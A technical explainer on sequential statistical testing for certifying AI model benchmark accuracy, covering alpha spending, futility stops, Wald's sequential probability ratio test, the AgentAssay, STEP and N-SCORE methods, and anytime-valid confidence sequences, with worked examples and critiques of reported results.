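Most of the saving in sample size comes from the second look, and looks after the fifth add little. In one of Pocock's examples, testing after every pair of patients required 116.6 patients on average, slightly more than the 115.2 needed with five looks. The only advantage he saw in very frequent looks was detecting extremely large differences sooner. This matters for benchmarks, where a model may be 15 points above the threshold. An evaluator could catch that case with one early look instead of dozens of extra ones.

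### Alpha spending, for looks at unplanned sizes

The boundaries so far assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks. Real evaluations rarely meet this assumption because some agent runs crash, a batch finishes late, or the evaluator has an unplanned number of results, such as 260, when the review meeting takes place.

Medical researchers ran into this problem in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. Its monitoring board had planned seven analyses with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. At the sixth, the test statistic was 2.82 against a cut-off of 2.23, and the board ended the trial almost a year early. DeMets and Lan recount that critics objected because the boundary assumed equal numbers of deaths between analyses, but the board had met according to the calendar, so the numbers were unequal. Critics also asked what would have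 happened to the boundary if the board had decided to meet again a month later.

Lan and DeMets introduced alpha spending in 1983. The evaluator fixes a function α*(t) in advance, rather than the cut-offs themselves. The function gives how much of the allowed chance of a false certificate the test may have used by the time a fraction t of the planned data is in. It rises from zero at t = 0 to the full allowance at t = 1. At each look, the evaluator sets the cut-off so that the chance of a first false certificate at that look equals the increase in α* since the previous look. This calculation depends only on the timing of the present and past looks, so the evaluator doesn't have to know how many more there will be.

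Lan and DeMets gave one function that imitates O'Brien–Fleming and another that imitates Pocock:

O'Brien–Fleming type: α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Pocock type: α*(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α/2. For an allowance of 2.5%, z is 2.241. The O'Brien–Fleming formula uses the flat-bar argument above to give the chance that a model exactly at the threshold, watched continuously, has reached the bar by time t. The Pocock formula has no such derivation. Lan and DeMets chose it because it is simple and gives nearly constant cut-offs.

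In the running example, t is the number of items so far divided by 1,000:

| Items | O'Brien–Fleming type: allowance used so far | Cut-off for z | Pocock type: allowance used so far | Cut-off for z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.00005% | 4.90 | 0.74% | 2.44 |
| 400 | 0.04% | 3.35 | 1.31% | 2.43 |
| 600 | 0.38% | 2.68 | 1.77% | 2.41 |
| 800 | 1.22% | 2.29 | 2.16% | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 2.03 | 2.50% | 2.39 |

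Lan and DeMets also tried spending the allowance at a constant rate, α*(t) = αt, which releases 0.5% at each of the five looks, the same amount that Bonferroni allots. The first cut-off is 2.58 under both methods, but the later constant-rate cut-offs fall to 2.49, 2.41, 2.34 and 2.28 because the calculation takes the overlap into account. A model would need 829 correct answers at the end, compared with 833 under Bonferroni.

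If the first look happens at 260 items instead of 200 and the evaluator has chosen the Pocock type, then t = 0.26 and the function releases 0.92% instead of 0.74%. The cut-off for z is therefore about 2.36, and the model needs 224 correct answers out of 260. If the next look still takes place at 400 items, the function releases only 0.38% there instead of 0.57%, so the second cut-off is slightly stricter than planned.

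These adjustments are usually small. *Sequential Analysis* gives an example of a two-sided 5% test with three looks, where the first look comes after 76 of the 198 observations instead of after 66. The significance level rises from 0.0226 to 0.0253 at the first look, falls from 0.0217 to 0.0204 at the second, and hardly changes at the third.

The evaluator can also skip a look and save its share of the allowed false-positive probability for later. In an example from *Spending functions*, a chapter of the gsDesign software manual, skipping the fourth of five planned analyses lowers the final cut-off from 2.025 to 2.01 and raises power from 90% to 90.4%.

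The planned total number of items is harder to change. If 30 of the 1,000 items turn out to be broken, the evaluator can treat the look at 970 as the last one and spend all the remaining alpha there. But an evaluator who has already looked at 1,000 items and spent the full 2.5% has no alpha left for another look, however close the model came to passing. Running 500 more items then would be the unplanned extension described earlier, and alpha spending does not make it legitimate.

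The method also doesn't let evaluators choose their looks according to the results. The calculation assumes that the timing of a look doesn't depend on the data, and an evaluator who adds a look because the model has almost reached the boundary breaks that assumption. DeMets and Lan report that the error rate rises very little with the two standard functions, even if a strong trend prompts the researchers to look more than twice as often. Deliberate abuse can at worst double the error rate, which in the running example would mean 5%, less than the 7% from five uncorrected looks. An evaluator with a stake in the outcome should still write the schedule down beforehand.

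### Stopping early to refuse a certificate

The boundaries above save almost no testing on a model whose accuracy is at or below the threshold. A futility stop solves this by ending the evaluation when certification has become unlikely.

A look that can only end in a refusal does not raise the rate of false certification, provided the refusal is final. If the developer can keep resubmitting a model whose accuracy is exactly 80%, five attempts with a 2.5% chance of passing each give it a 12% chance of passing at least once.

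In the clearest case, the model can no longer pass. Under O'Brien–Fleming, a model with 625 correct answers after 800 items couldn't reach the required 826 even if it answered the remaining 200 correctly. More often, passing is possible but improbable, and the evaluator has to estimate the conditional power, which is the probability of ending with a certificate given the results so far and an assumed true accuracy for the model.

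The assumed accuracy makes a great difference. Suppose a model has 320 correct answers after 400 items, or 80%. To reach 826, it needs 506 of the remaining 600. Its chance of doing so is about 70% if its true accuracy is 85%, about 7% at 82%, and about 0.4% at 80%. The accuracy the developer hoped for may be too optimistic, and the accuracy observed so far is a noisy estimate. *Sequential Analysis* mentions a compromise in which the evaluator updates the original expectation with the data.

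A cruder rule is to stop at any early look where z is zero or less, meaning the model got 80% or fewer of the items right. For a model at exactly 80%, this cuts the average number of items from nearly 1,000 to under 500. The rule loses some power, because a model at 85% has about a 3% chance of scoring 160 or less on the first 200 items, and the evaluator would then wrongly give up on it. Waiting until 400 items before allowing a futility stop reduces this risk to less than 0.5%. Beta spending is more systematic: it distributes the allowed probability of missing a good model over the looks, just as alpha spending distributes the probability of false certification.

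Futility stops prevent some false certificates, so an evaluator may lower the cut-offs for passing in response. The futility rule is then binding, meaning that the guarantee holds only if the evaluator always obeys it. If they sometimes keep testing after a futility stop, models that would have been rejected can pass, and the overall rate of false certification can exceed the allowance. With a non-binding rule, the evaluator calculates the cut-offs for passing as if the futility stops did not exist, so they can ignore a stop without breaking the guarantee.

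In the example from *Spending functions*, the cut-offs give a false positive rate of 2.43% if the researchers ignore every futility stop and 2.27% if they obey them all. The binding version could use the 0.16-point difference, but that is a small gain for giving up the freedom to continue past a futility stop. When the treatment has no effect, obeying the stops reduces the average sample to 480 patients, from a maximum of 875.

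The non-binding kind is nearly always the better choice for benchmarks, because a developer may still want a failing model's full score, and a leaderboard may require it.

### A trial on 206 vision-language models

Arviv and colleagues applied group-sequential testing to 206 models on the Open VLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that answer questions about images. They replayed recorded answers to about 14,400 items from six datasets. A small language model scored the answers, and a model's overall score was the plain average of its six dataset scores. They used Pocock-type spending and looked at the results after the first 600 items and then after every 100 more.

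They proposed six reasons to stop:

- **Efficacy:** the difference between two models is statistically significant.
- **Equivalence:** the difference is within a margin too small to matter.
- **Precision:** the confidence interval around a score is narrow enough.
- **Threshold crossing:** the score is confidently above or below a set level.
- **Futility:** a meaningful difference has become unlikely.
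- **Diminishing returns:** further items would barely narrow the interval.

The running example uses the fourth of these. An evaluator may combine them freely. The adjusted intervals at all the planned looks hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the evaluator can stop at any of those looks for any reason.

For a single model's score, a margin of 3 points either way took about 15% of the items, a margin of 2 points about 30%, and a margin of 1.5 points about half. After that the interval narrowed slowly, from a full width of 2.9 points after 8,000 items to 2.7 after all 14,400, largely because some datasets are small. Each dataset counts equally towards the overall score, but the smallest has 951 items and the largest 7,299. Once the small datasets run out, extra items can only tighten the estimates that are already precise.

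The number of looks is part of the reason the test needs more items. Looking every 100 items from 600 to 14,400 makes 139 looks. Pocock's table stops at 20 looks, where the two-sided level at each look is already down to 0.0075 (z = 2.67). For the schedule used here, the critical z is roughly 2.8 to 2.9. This makes intervals about 45% wider than ordinary ones, so a given margin takes about twice as many items.

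The reported figures fit this estimate. At an accuracy of 60%, an ordinary 95% interval reaches a margin of 3 points after about 1,020 items. With a constant of 2.84, it takes about 2,150 items, almost exactly 15% of the benchmark. Arviv and colleagues warn that samples of 1,000 items or fewer often leave a margin of more than 5.5 points. That is true of their own intervals near the start, but an ordinary interval for a single planned look at 1,000 items would have a margin of about 3 points.

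Reducing the number of looks to five, at 900, 1,800, 3,600, 7,200 and 14,400 items, would lower the constant to about 2.5 and cut the number of items needed for a given margin by more than a fifth. Some of that saving would be lost because evaluations would run further past their target before the next look.

Three case studies combined several of the stopping rules. Ranking five models from the top 15, with a 2-point equivalence margin, took 60% of the items. Deciding whether a new model beat an old one by at least 2 points took 63%. The third case study, which is closest to certification, dropped models scoring below 60 points and estimated the others' scores to within 2 points. It used 30% of the items and dropped 86 models early. Without the 60-point threshold it would have used 50%, which seems inconsistent with the 30% reported elsewhere for the same 2-point margin.

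Arviv and colleagues ran a sequential test on 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50, stopping as soon as a difference was significant. If the models were more than 2 points apart, the test usually skipped at least 60% of the items. If they were less than 1.2 points apart, it typically used the whole benchmark. The sequential test separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 items separated 55%.

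The sequential test could use up to 14,400 items, twelve times as many as the fixed sample, and did so for the closest pairs, so this comparison doesn't show that sequential testing extracts more from the same data. On the same number of items it is the weaker test, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. At 1,200 items it requires a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, while the fixed test requires about 2. A single look at the full benchmark would almost certainly have separated more than 76% of the pairs, and one at around 6,900 items would have separated close to 76%.

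With a fixed sample, anyone who computes a confidence interval can see the failures, because the interval includes zero, although the paper says they are "not visible to the user". The fixed design lacks a planned way to continue sampling. The sequential test uses few items on easy pairs and many on hard ones, without requiring anyone to know beforehand which are which. Measuring this benefit would require giving the fixed design as many items per pair as the sequential test used on average.

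## Tests that can stop after any single item

An evaluator who grades each answer as it arrives can check whether to stop after every item instead of after every 200. If the evaluator stops early only to certify the model, the extra checks save few additional items, since most of the saving comes from the first few checks. The extra checks save many more items if the evaluator also stops early to refuse certification.

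### Stopping once the result is settled

The one-look test in the running example requires 825 right answers out of 1,000. A model has passed once it gives its 825th right answer, and has failed once it gives its 176th wrong one, because it can then get at most 824 right. Statisticians call stopping at either point curtailment.

Curtailment does not change the test's error rate or power, because every evaluation ends with the verdict the full test would have given. This holds for any order of items, even if all the hard ones come first. The other tests below need the items in random order.

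The saving depends on the model:

| True accuracy | Average items until the result is settled |
|---|---|
| 50% | 352 |
| 60% | 440 |
| 70% | 587 |
| 80% | 880 |
| 85% | 970 |
| 90% | 917 |
| 95% | 868 |

Curtailment ends the test early for a poor model, which soon exceeds the 175 wrong answers allowed. But it saves at most 17.5% of the items for a good model, because even a model that makes no mistakes must give 825 right answers to pass.

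Eisenberg and Ghosh (1980), in *Curtailed and Uniformly Most Powerful Sequential Tests*, showed that some curtailed tests are uniformly most powerful. For a test like this one, that means no other test with the same error allowance and the same maximum number of items has a better chance of certifying a good model, whatever its accuracy. To save more items, an evaluator has to give up some power or accept a larger maximum.

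### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The classic method for testing even fewer items comes from *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). Abraham Wald developed it during the Second World War for industrial quality control, and Alan Turing independently developed a similar method for codebreaking.

The evaluator first names the threshold, 80%, and an accuracy at which they would want a model to pass, here 85%. After each answer, they calculate the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the answers so far would be for a model at 85% than for one at 80%. The ratio starts at 1.

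A right answer has a probability of 0.85 under one hypothesis and 0.80 under the other, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.85/0.80 = 1.0625. A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. It is easier to add than to multiply, so evaluators usually work with the natural logarithm. A right answer then adds 0.061 and a wrong one subtracts 0.288:

log-likelihood ratio = 0.061 × (right answers) − 0.288 × (wrong answers)

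One wrong answer cancels nearly five right ones.

The evaluator also chooses two error rates. Here α is the 2.5% allowance for certifying a model at 80%, and β is the chance of refusing a model at 85%, which we set at 10%. Wald's rule is then:

- certify when the log-likelihood ratio reaches ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 36 = 3.58
- refuse when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln 0.103 = −2.28
- otherwise run another item

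A model that gets its first 60 items right passes immediately, and one that gets its first eight wrong fails. If the test reaches 400 items, the model passes with 341 right answers and fails with 323.

The lucky model described earlier, with a true accuracy of 80%, had 337 right answers after 400 items. An evaluator who repeated the ordinary test would have certified it then, because its z was 2.13. Its log-likelihood ratio was 2.31, too low to certify the model under Wald's rule, so the evaluation continues. The log-likelihood ratio falls to −0.20 after 600 items and −3.75 after 800, so the evaluator refuses the certificate somewhere between 600 and 800 items, assuming the ratio never reached the upper threshold between tallies.

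### Why the two thresholds limit the errors

Any sequence of answers that ends in a certificate must be at least 36 times as probable for a model at 85% accuracy as for a model at 80%, because the evaluator stops and certifies only when the ratio is that high. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences shows that the 85% model is at least 36 times as likely to be certified as the 80% model. If the 85% model is certified 90% of the time, the 80% model is certified at most 0.90/36 = 2.5% of the time.

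The same argument applies to refusals. Every sequence that ends in a refusal is at most 0.103 times as probable for a model with 85% accuracy as for one with 80%. If the evaluator refuses the 80% model in 97.5% of evaluations, they refuse the 85% model in at most 10%.

This argument doesn't depend on how many times the evaluator checks the results, so they can check after every item or less often, for example after each batch of 200, using the same thresholds.

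The 2.5% figure assumes that the better model passes exactly 90% of the time, but in practice it passes slightly more often. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes, proves a bound of 1/36, or 2.8%, without this assumption. The true rate is probably just under 2.5% here, because the ratio usually lands a little beyond the threshold. An evaluator who wants a strict 2.5% guarantee can certify at a ratio of 40 instead of 36, since 1/40 is 2.5%. For a model at 85%, this adds about 11 items on average.

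### How many items the test needs

Wald also found a simple way to estimate the average length. If each item changes the log-likelihood ratio by some average amount, then

average number of items = (average final value) / (average change per item)

For a model with 85% accuracy, the average change per item is 0.85 × 0.0606 − 0.15 × 0.2877 = 0.00838. The final value is about 3.58 in 90% of evaluations and about −2.28 in the other 10%, which averages to 3.00. Dividing this average final value by the average change per item gives an average of 358 items. For a model with 80% accuracy, the average change per item is −0.00904 and the average final value is −2.13, which gives an average of 236 items.

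The fixed test with the same aims needs 617. Wald's test therefore saves 42% on the good model and 62% on the one at the threshold. (The formula ignores the overshoot past the thresholds, which adds about ten items in each case.)

Curtailing the 617-item test would only reduce its average length to about 605 items if the model's true accuracy is 85%, and 520 if it is 80%. *Randomized Sequential Tests* (1970) compares curtailed tests with Wald's for right-or-wrong data at equal error rates, and finds Wald's better if the evaluator may use randomised versions of it. A Pocock test with five looks comes much closer to Wald's, averaging about 420 items at 85%. Looking after every item instead saves about 60 more.

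Other accuracies give these approximate results:

| True accuracy | Chance of certification | Average items |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 0.7% | 180 |
| 80% | 2.5% | 236 |
| 81% | 8% | 320 |
| 82% | 24% | 425 |
| 83% | 50% | 480 |
| 84% | 76% | 440 |
| 85% | 90% | 358 |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 140 |

At every accuracy in the table, the chance of certification is within about five percentage points of the chance under the fixed 617-item test. It is well below the chance under the full 1,000-item test, which certifies a model with 83% accuracy in 68% of evaluations. An evaluator who wants to certify such models more often can name a second accuracy closer to 80%, but the test will then take longer.

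### What the optimality theorem covers

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test at the two chosen accuracies, 80% and 85%, needs fewer items on average at either accuracy. This holds for any kind of test, regardless of how many looks it takes.

The 2003 lecture notes call this result "unexpectedly strong". Even a test that is allowed to be slower on models at 80% cannot be quicker on models at 85%.

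The theorem covers only accuracies of 80% and 85%, and the averages in the table are highest between them, at about 83%. The test therefore uses the most items on models for which the verdict presumably matters least to an evaluator who chose those two accuracies. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that the average there can exceed the length of the fixed test. It doesn't in the running example, but it would if α and β were both lowered to 0.1%. The fixed test would then need about 2,200 items, and Wald's test would average about 2,700 on a model at 82.6%.

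Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test makes the worst of these averages as small as possible. Gary Lorden answered with a test that adds a third accuracy between the two, such as 82.6%. The evaluator runs two one-sided tests at once, one that can reject 80% and one that can reject 85%, each in favour of the middle value, and stops as soon as either succeeds. As items accumulate, the passing and failing scores move closer together until they meet. With thresholds that strictly guarantee the 2.5% and 10% error rates, they meet at about 1,380 items, so the test can't run longer than that.

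### Putting a limit on the length

Wald's original test has no maximum number of items. It ends with probability one, and the lecture notes show that the chance of its still running shrinks exponentially with the number of items. But a pool of 1,000 items would run out before the test reached a decision in about 10% of evaluations of a model with 82.6% accuracy, and in 2% or 3% of evaluations of a model with 85% accuracy.

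The evaluator can truncate the test, which means ending it at a fixed maximum number of items whatever the ratio. In the simplest version, the evaluator then refuses a certificate to any model whose result is still undecided. This can't raise the rate of false certification, but in the running example it lowers power at 85% by about two points.

A more lenient version would certify an undecided model if the ratio is above 1, which at 1,000 items means at least 826 correct answers. This recovers most of the lost power but adds roughly a third of a percentage point to the false certification rate, so the evaluator would have to raise the upper threshold to compensate.

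A third possibility is to report no decision. *Binomial SPRT*, part of the manual for the clinical-trials package gsDesign, gives an example in which doctors test whether a treatment's response rate is 10% or 35%. They first check the results after 10 patients and include at most 25. If four or fewer of 25 patients respond, they reject the 35% rate. If seven or more respond, they reject the 10% rate, and if five or six respond, they can reject neither.

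In the example, truncation also lowered the chance of a false positive from the intended 8% to below 5%. The manual recommends adjusting the inputs and recalculating until the actual error rates are acceptable. For right-or-wrong data, a computer can calculate these rates exactly, using the same step-by-step method that gives Pocock's boundary.

### AgentAssay: has an agent got worse?

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's test to AI agents after a developer changes a prompt, a tool or the underlying model. The agent attempts the same scenario repeatedly, so the success rate applies to that scenario, not to a population of tasks. The aim is to reduce the cost of testing, since a suite of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each, at $5 to $15 a run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check.

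In the paper's worked example, the agent should succeed 90% of the time, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 80%, with α = 5% and β = 10%. Bhardwaj gives 109 runs for a fixed test. For the sequential test, he gives an average of 52 runs if the agent is still at 90% and 34 if it has fallen to 80%, which would be reductions of 52% and 69%.

The paper's own formulas give different numbers. The thresholds are ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 and ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. The average final value is −1.99 for an agent at 90% and 2.38 for one at 80%, and the average changes per run are −0.0367 and 0.0444. Dividing the final value by the change per run gives an average of about 54 runs in both cases. The fixed-sample formula cited in the example gives 190 runs, not 109, and it is meant for comparing two samples. Testing one agent against a fixed rate takes about 102 runs, so the saving is a little under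 half in both cases, which is still substantial.

Bhardwaj reports that the test reduced the number of runs by 78% in experiments with five models and three scenarios. The formulas predict a saving that large only for agents whose true rate is far from both rates in the test. For example, an agent that never fails passes after 20 runs.

A pass from this test is also weaker than a certificate. The test starts from the assumption that the agent still works, so α limits false alarms and β limits false passes. An agent whose success rate has fallen to 80% passes 10% of the time, and one at 85% passes about half the time. Passing is evidence that the success rate is above 80%, not that it is 90%. To issue a certificate with a 2.5% error allowance, an evaluator would have to set β to 2.5%.

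### STEP: comparing two robots within a fixed budget

Robot trials are slow because someone has to reset the scene each time, and researchers often run only 10 to 60 per policy (the trained program that controls the robot). *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test called STEP for deciding which of two policies succeeds more often. Evaluators apply it after every pair of trials, one per policy, up to a maximum they set beforehand.

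Wald's test doesn't apply directly because it needs two specific hypotheses, and "the new policy is no better" covers every pair of success rates in which the new policy's rate is equal or lower. STEP has to keep its error rate within the allowed limit for every such pair. The hardest cases are pairs with equal success rates, so it is enough to check about 100 such rates between 0 and 1.

STEP divides the error allowance equally among the trials. With an allowance of 5% and a maximum of 500 trials per policy, each trial adds 0.01 percentage points to the amount the test can use. Any amount left unused at one trial carries over to the next. STEP thus uses the constant-rate alpha spending that Lan and DeMets tried in 1983, and checks the results after every trial.

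The calculation takes place before the evaluation starts, one trial at a time:

1. For each shared success rate, a computer finds the chance of every possible pair of success counts among evaluations that are still running.
2. It marks as many of these pairs as possible as wins for the new policy, while keeping the total chance of a false win within the allowance released so far. Pairs that rarely happen by luck use up the least allowance, so it tends to mark those first.
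3. It removes the evaluations that would have stopped and moves on to the next trial.

The same method would be simpler for certification, because only one accuracy, 80%, needs checking. In the running example, each item would add 0.0025 percentage points to the allowed chance of wrongly certifying a model at 80%. After 32 items the total would be 0.08%, just above the 0.079% chance that such a model gets 32 in a row right. A model that made no errors would be certified after 32 items, compared with 60 under Wald's thresholds.

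Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with two earlier sequential methods. Tze Leung Lai's relies on a normal approximation, and the other keeps its guarantee for any number of trials. They also ran Wald's test with the success rates observed in the full data filled in, which no real evaluator could do, to see roughly how fast a test could be. On three simulated tasks, with up to 500 trials per policy, the methods stopped after this many:

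| Task | Success rates | STEP | Lai | Any number of trials | Wald, rates filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 8% and 39% | 36 | 36 | 33 | 26 |
| Eggplant in basket | 40% and 56% | 131 | 125 | 192 | 128 |
| Stack cubes | 0% and 3% | 225 | 417 | 329 | 135 |
| Total | | 392 | 578 | 554 | 289 |

The saving of "up to 32%" is the difference between 392 and 578 trials. All of it comes from the cube-stacking task, where one policy never succeeded and the normal approximation works badly. On the other two tasks together, STEP needed six more trials than Lai's method. Each figure is also a single stopping time from one set of recorded trials, so it depends partly on chance. STEP's advantage seems real for very high or very low success rates, so it is relevant to benchmarks that models nearly always pass or nearly always fail.

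The total is larger than it had to be. The researchers wanted to show that one policy was better on all three tasks, and gave each task a 1% error allowance to keep the overall error rate at 3%. But if the policy isn't better on some task, claiming that it's better on all three requires a false win on that task, which has at most a 1% chance. They could have given each task the full 3% and stopped sooner. Likewise, an evaluator who certifies a model only if it passes every benchmark can give each benchmark the full error allowance.

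Setting a high maximum number of trials adds few trials to a test. On a towel-folding task with success rates of 56% and 92%, STEP stopped after 19 trials when the maximum was 50, and after 23 when it was 500. Close comparisons still need many trials, though. None of the methods could separate two policies with 68 and 76 successes in 100 trials each. Snyder and colleagues estimated that for gaps of this size, even Wald's test, given the true rates, would need a maximum of about 500 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

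### Scores between 0 and 1

STEP only works for success or failure, but many tasks naturally allow partial credit. A robot that completes five of six steps has done better than one that never moves, but a binary score counts both as failures. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) introduced N-SCORE, a test that accepts any score between 0 and 1.

N-SCORE keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the evaluator multiplies it by

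1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method chooses from the earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, this factor averages at most 1, so the evidence rarely grows large, much as a gambler rarely gets rich on bets that don't favour them. The evaluator declares the new policy better when the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% allowance. The paper's theorem describes α as a limit on the chance that a declared winner is not really better. What the method actually limits is the chance of declaring a winner when the new policy is no better.

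The researchers replayed recorded trials of two robot policies on ten tasks, and counted every undecided comparison as using its full budget:

| | Fixed budget | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five hardware tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Most of this gain comes from the partial-credit scores. An older method for scores between 0 and 1 needed 604 trials in simulation and 260 on hardware when it used the same scores, so it was about as fast as N-SCORE in simulation and faster on hardware. N-SCORE did better in other comparisons, including one of reinforcement-learning programs where it needed 267 trials and the older method needed 677.

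Partial credit also changes what the test measures. A policy can complete more steps on average and still finish the whole task less often, so a higher average score doesn't establish a higher success rate. An evaluator certifying that a coding agent solves 80% of its tasks can't use the average share of unit tests passed instead, even if a stopping rule based on that average would stop sooner.

For plain success or failure, STEP was still the fastest, averaging 95 trials on artificial data compared with 118 for N-SCORE. Snyder and colleagues attribute the difference to unused error allowance. N-SCORE's guarantee holds however long an evaluation runs, so an evaluation that ends at a fixed maximum never uses the part of the allowance that covers later trials.

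## Confidence intervals that stay valid at every look

N-SCORE keeps its error guarantee however long an evaluation runs. Statisticians call a method anytime-valid if its error guarantee holds whenever, and for whatever reason, data collection stops. Intervals can have this property too if they form a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, usually one after each item, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true accuracy.

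Its guarantee looks almost the same on paper as that of an ordinary interval:

- Ordinary interval: for every n, the chance that the interval after n items contains the true accuracy is at least 95%.
- Confidence sequence: the chance that, for every n, the interval after n items contains the true accuracy is at least 95%.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that confidence sequences differ from ordinary intervals mainly in putting "for every n" inside the probability, so the 95% guarantee covers all looks together. If a thousand evaluators each keep updating an ordinary 95% interval, about 50 of them will have a wrong interval at any given look, but not always the same 50. After 1,000 evenly spaced looks, about 530 will have had a wrong interval at least once. With 95% confidence sequences, at most about 50 ever would.

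Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that this guarantee is equivalent to the interval containing the true accuracy 95% of the time, whenever the evaluator stops. It holds even if the evaluator runs all 1,000 items and then reports the interval from item 400. Because the guarantee covers all the intervals at once, the evaluator may keep only the overlap of the intervals so far, so the lower end never falls.

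Certification needs only the lower end of each interval, so the evaluator can assign the whole 2.5% error allowance to that end. The model passes at the first item where the lower end rises above 80%.

### Dividing the allowance among endless looks

The oldest way to build a confidence sequence extends Bonferroni's argument. Each look still gets a share of the error allowance, but because there is no last look, equal shares would add up to infinity. The shares must therefore shrink fast enough that their total stays within the allowance.

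Shares proportional to 1/k², where k is the number of the look, shrink fast enough because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) gives the resulting rule, in which look k gets 6/(π²k²) of the allowance. Out of 2.5%, the first look gets 1.52%, the second 0.38% and the fifth 0.06%. Any power of k above 1 would work, but shares proportional to 1/k would not, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit.

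Checking after every item with these shares is very wasteful, because neighbouring looks use nearly all the same data and hardly need separate shares. The look after the thousandth item gets 0.0000015%, which puts the cut-off for z at about 5.5, or 871 correct answers out of 1,000.

The remedy is to group the items into blocks that double in length: item 1, items 2–3, items 4–7, and so on. Each block gets one share. Item 1,000 is in the tenth block, which runs from 512 to 1,023, and that block gets 0.015%. Within a block the evaluator uses a flat bar, as in the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, so the model passes if its surplus over 80% reaches some number b. For a model at exactly 80%, the chance of reaching b by the end of the block is at most

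exp(−b²/(2V))

where V is the variance of the surplus at the end of the block, here 0.16 × 1,024, or about 164. Setting this equal to the block's share gives b = 53.7, so the model needs 854 correct answers at 1,000 items. That is still a lot more than the 825 for a single look, but far fewer than 871.

Solving for b in general gives √(2V ln(1/share)), and the logarithm splits into three parts:

ln(1/share) = ln(1/α) + 2 ln k + 0.5

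Because the blocks double, k is roughly the logarithm of the number of items, so ln k is roughly the logarithm of a logarithm. This iterated-logarithm term grows very slowly. Going from a thousand items to a million moves the evaluation from the tenth block to the twentieth and raises 2 ln k from 4.6 to 6.0. Some growth is necessary because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, z for a model at the threshold eventually passes any fixed cut-off.

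Howard and colleagues use a more careful version of this argument, which they call stitching. For right-or-wrong scores, their formula gives the interval

observed accuracy ± 0.85 × √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α))/n)

With α at 5%, the margin after 1,000 items is 6.5 points, compared with at most 3.1 points for the ordinary margin. A simpler block argument from the Cer-Eval paper by Wang and colleagues gives 9.6 points, so the margin depends heavily on the details of the proof. Howard and colleagues advise against using their formula unless a simple closed form is essential. They also give bounds that need a computer, one of which stays within twice the ordinary width over five orders of magnitude of sample size.

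Bax and colleagues propose softening the cut-offs in a different way, by requiring significance at several looks. If the model must be significant at three looks to pass, each look's share can be three times as large, because a false certificate now requires three false alarms. They show that even when the model must be significant at a fixed proportion of all looks, the requirement at each look must eventually become stricter.

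### When the gap is unknown in advance

Could a cleverer method get rid of the iterated logarithm? Wang and colleagues prove that it can't, if the evaluator doesn't know beforehand how precise the result has to be. Certification is a case of this. To decide whether a model is above 80%, the evaluator needs enough precision to tell its true accuracy from 80%, and the distance between the two is exactly what nobody knows. If ε is that distance and δ is the allowed chance of failure, the number of items needed is of the order of

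(ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε)) / ε²

Their plain sequential algorithm, which tests items in random order and stops when its interval is narrow enough, achieves this rate. The proof that nothing does fundamentally better rests on a theorem that Roger Farrell published in 1964. (As printed, the second half of the theorem would rule out their own algorithm. The proof makes clear that it is meant to exclude only methods whose requirement grows more slowly than the formula.)

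The unavoidable part is small. With δ at 2.5%, ln(1/δ) is 3.7. The value of ln ln(1/ε) is 1.1 for a model 5 points above the threshold and 1.7 for a model half a point above. The smaller gap raises the numerator by 12%, while dividing by ε² multiplies the requirement by 100. Because the theorem leaves out the constants, it shows how the requirement grows but not how many items a particular evaluation needs.

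Farrell's result also doesn't prevent an evaluator from doing well at one particular gap, because it concerns ever smaller gaps. Wald's test, which is built around a gap of 5 points, has no iterated logarithm in its expected sample size, but it performs worse at other gaps.

### Betting against an accuracy

The more efficient confidence sequences come from an idea that the French mathematician Jean Ville developed in the 1930s. To test whether a model's accuracy is 80%, the evaluator bets against that figure at odds that would be fair if it were correct. Large winnings are strong evidence that the accuracy is not 80%.

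The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each item, they multiply it by

1 + λ(x − m)

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the accuracy under test, and λ sets how aggressively to bet. With m at 0.80 and λ at 0.3125, a right answer multiplies the stake by 1.0625 and a wrong one by 0.75.

These are the same factors as in Wald's test of 85% against 80%, so the stake is the likelihood ratio. A bet on accuracy q against accuracy m uses λ = (q − m)/(m(1 − m)), which here is 0.05/0.16.

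If the model's accuracy is exactly 80%, the factor averages 0.8 × 1.0625 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 1, so the evaluator breaks even on average. If the accuracy is lower, the factor averages less than 1. In both cases, no stopping rule can raise the average final stake above 1. A running measure of evidence with this property is called an e-process.

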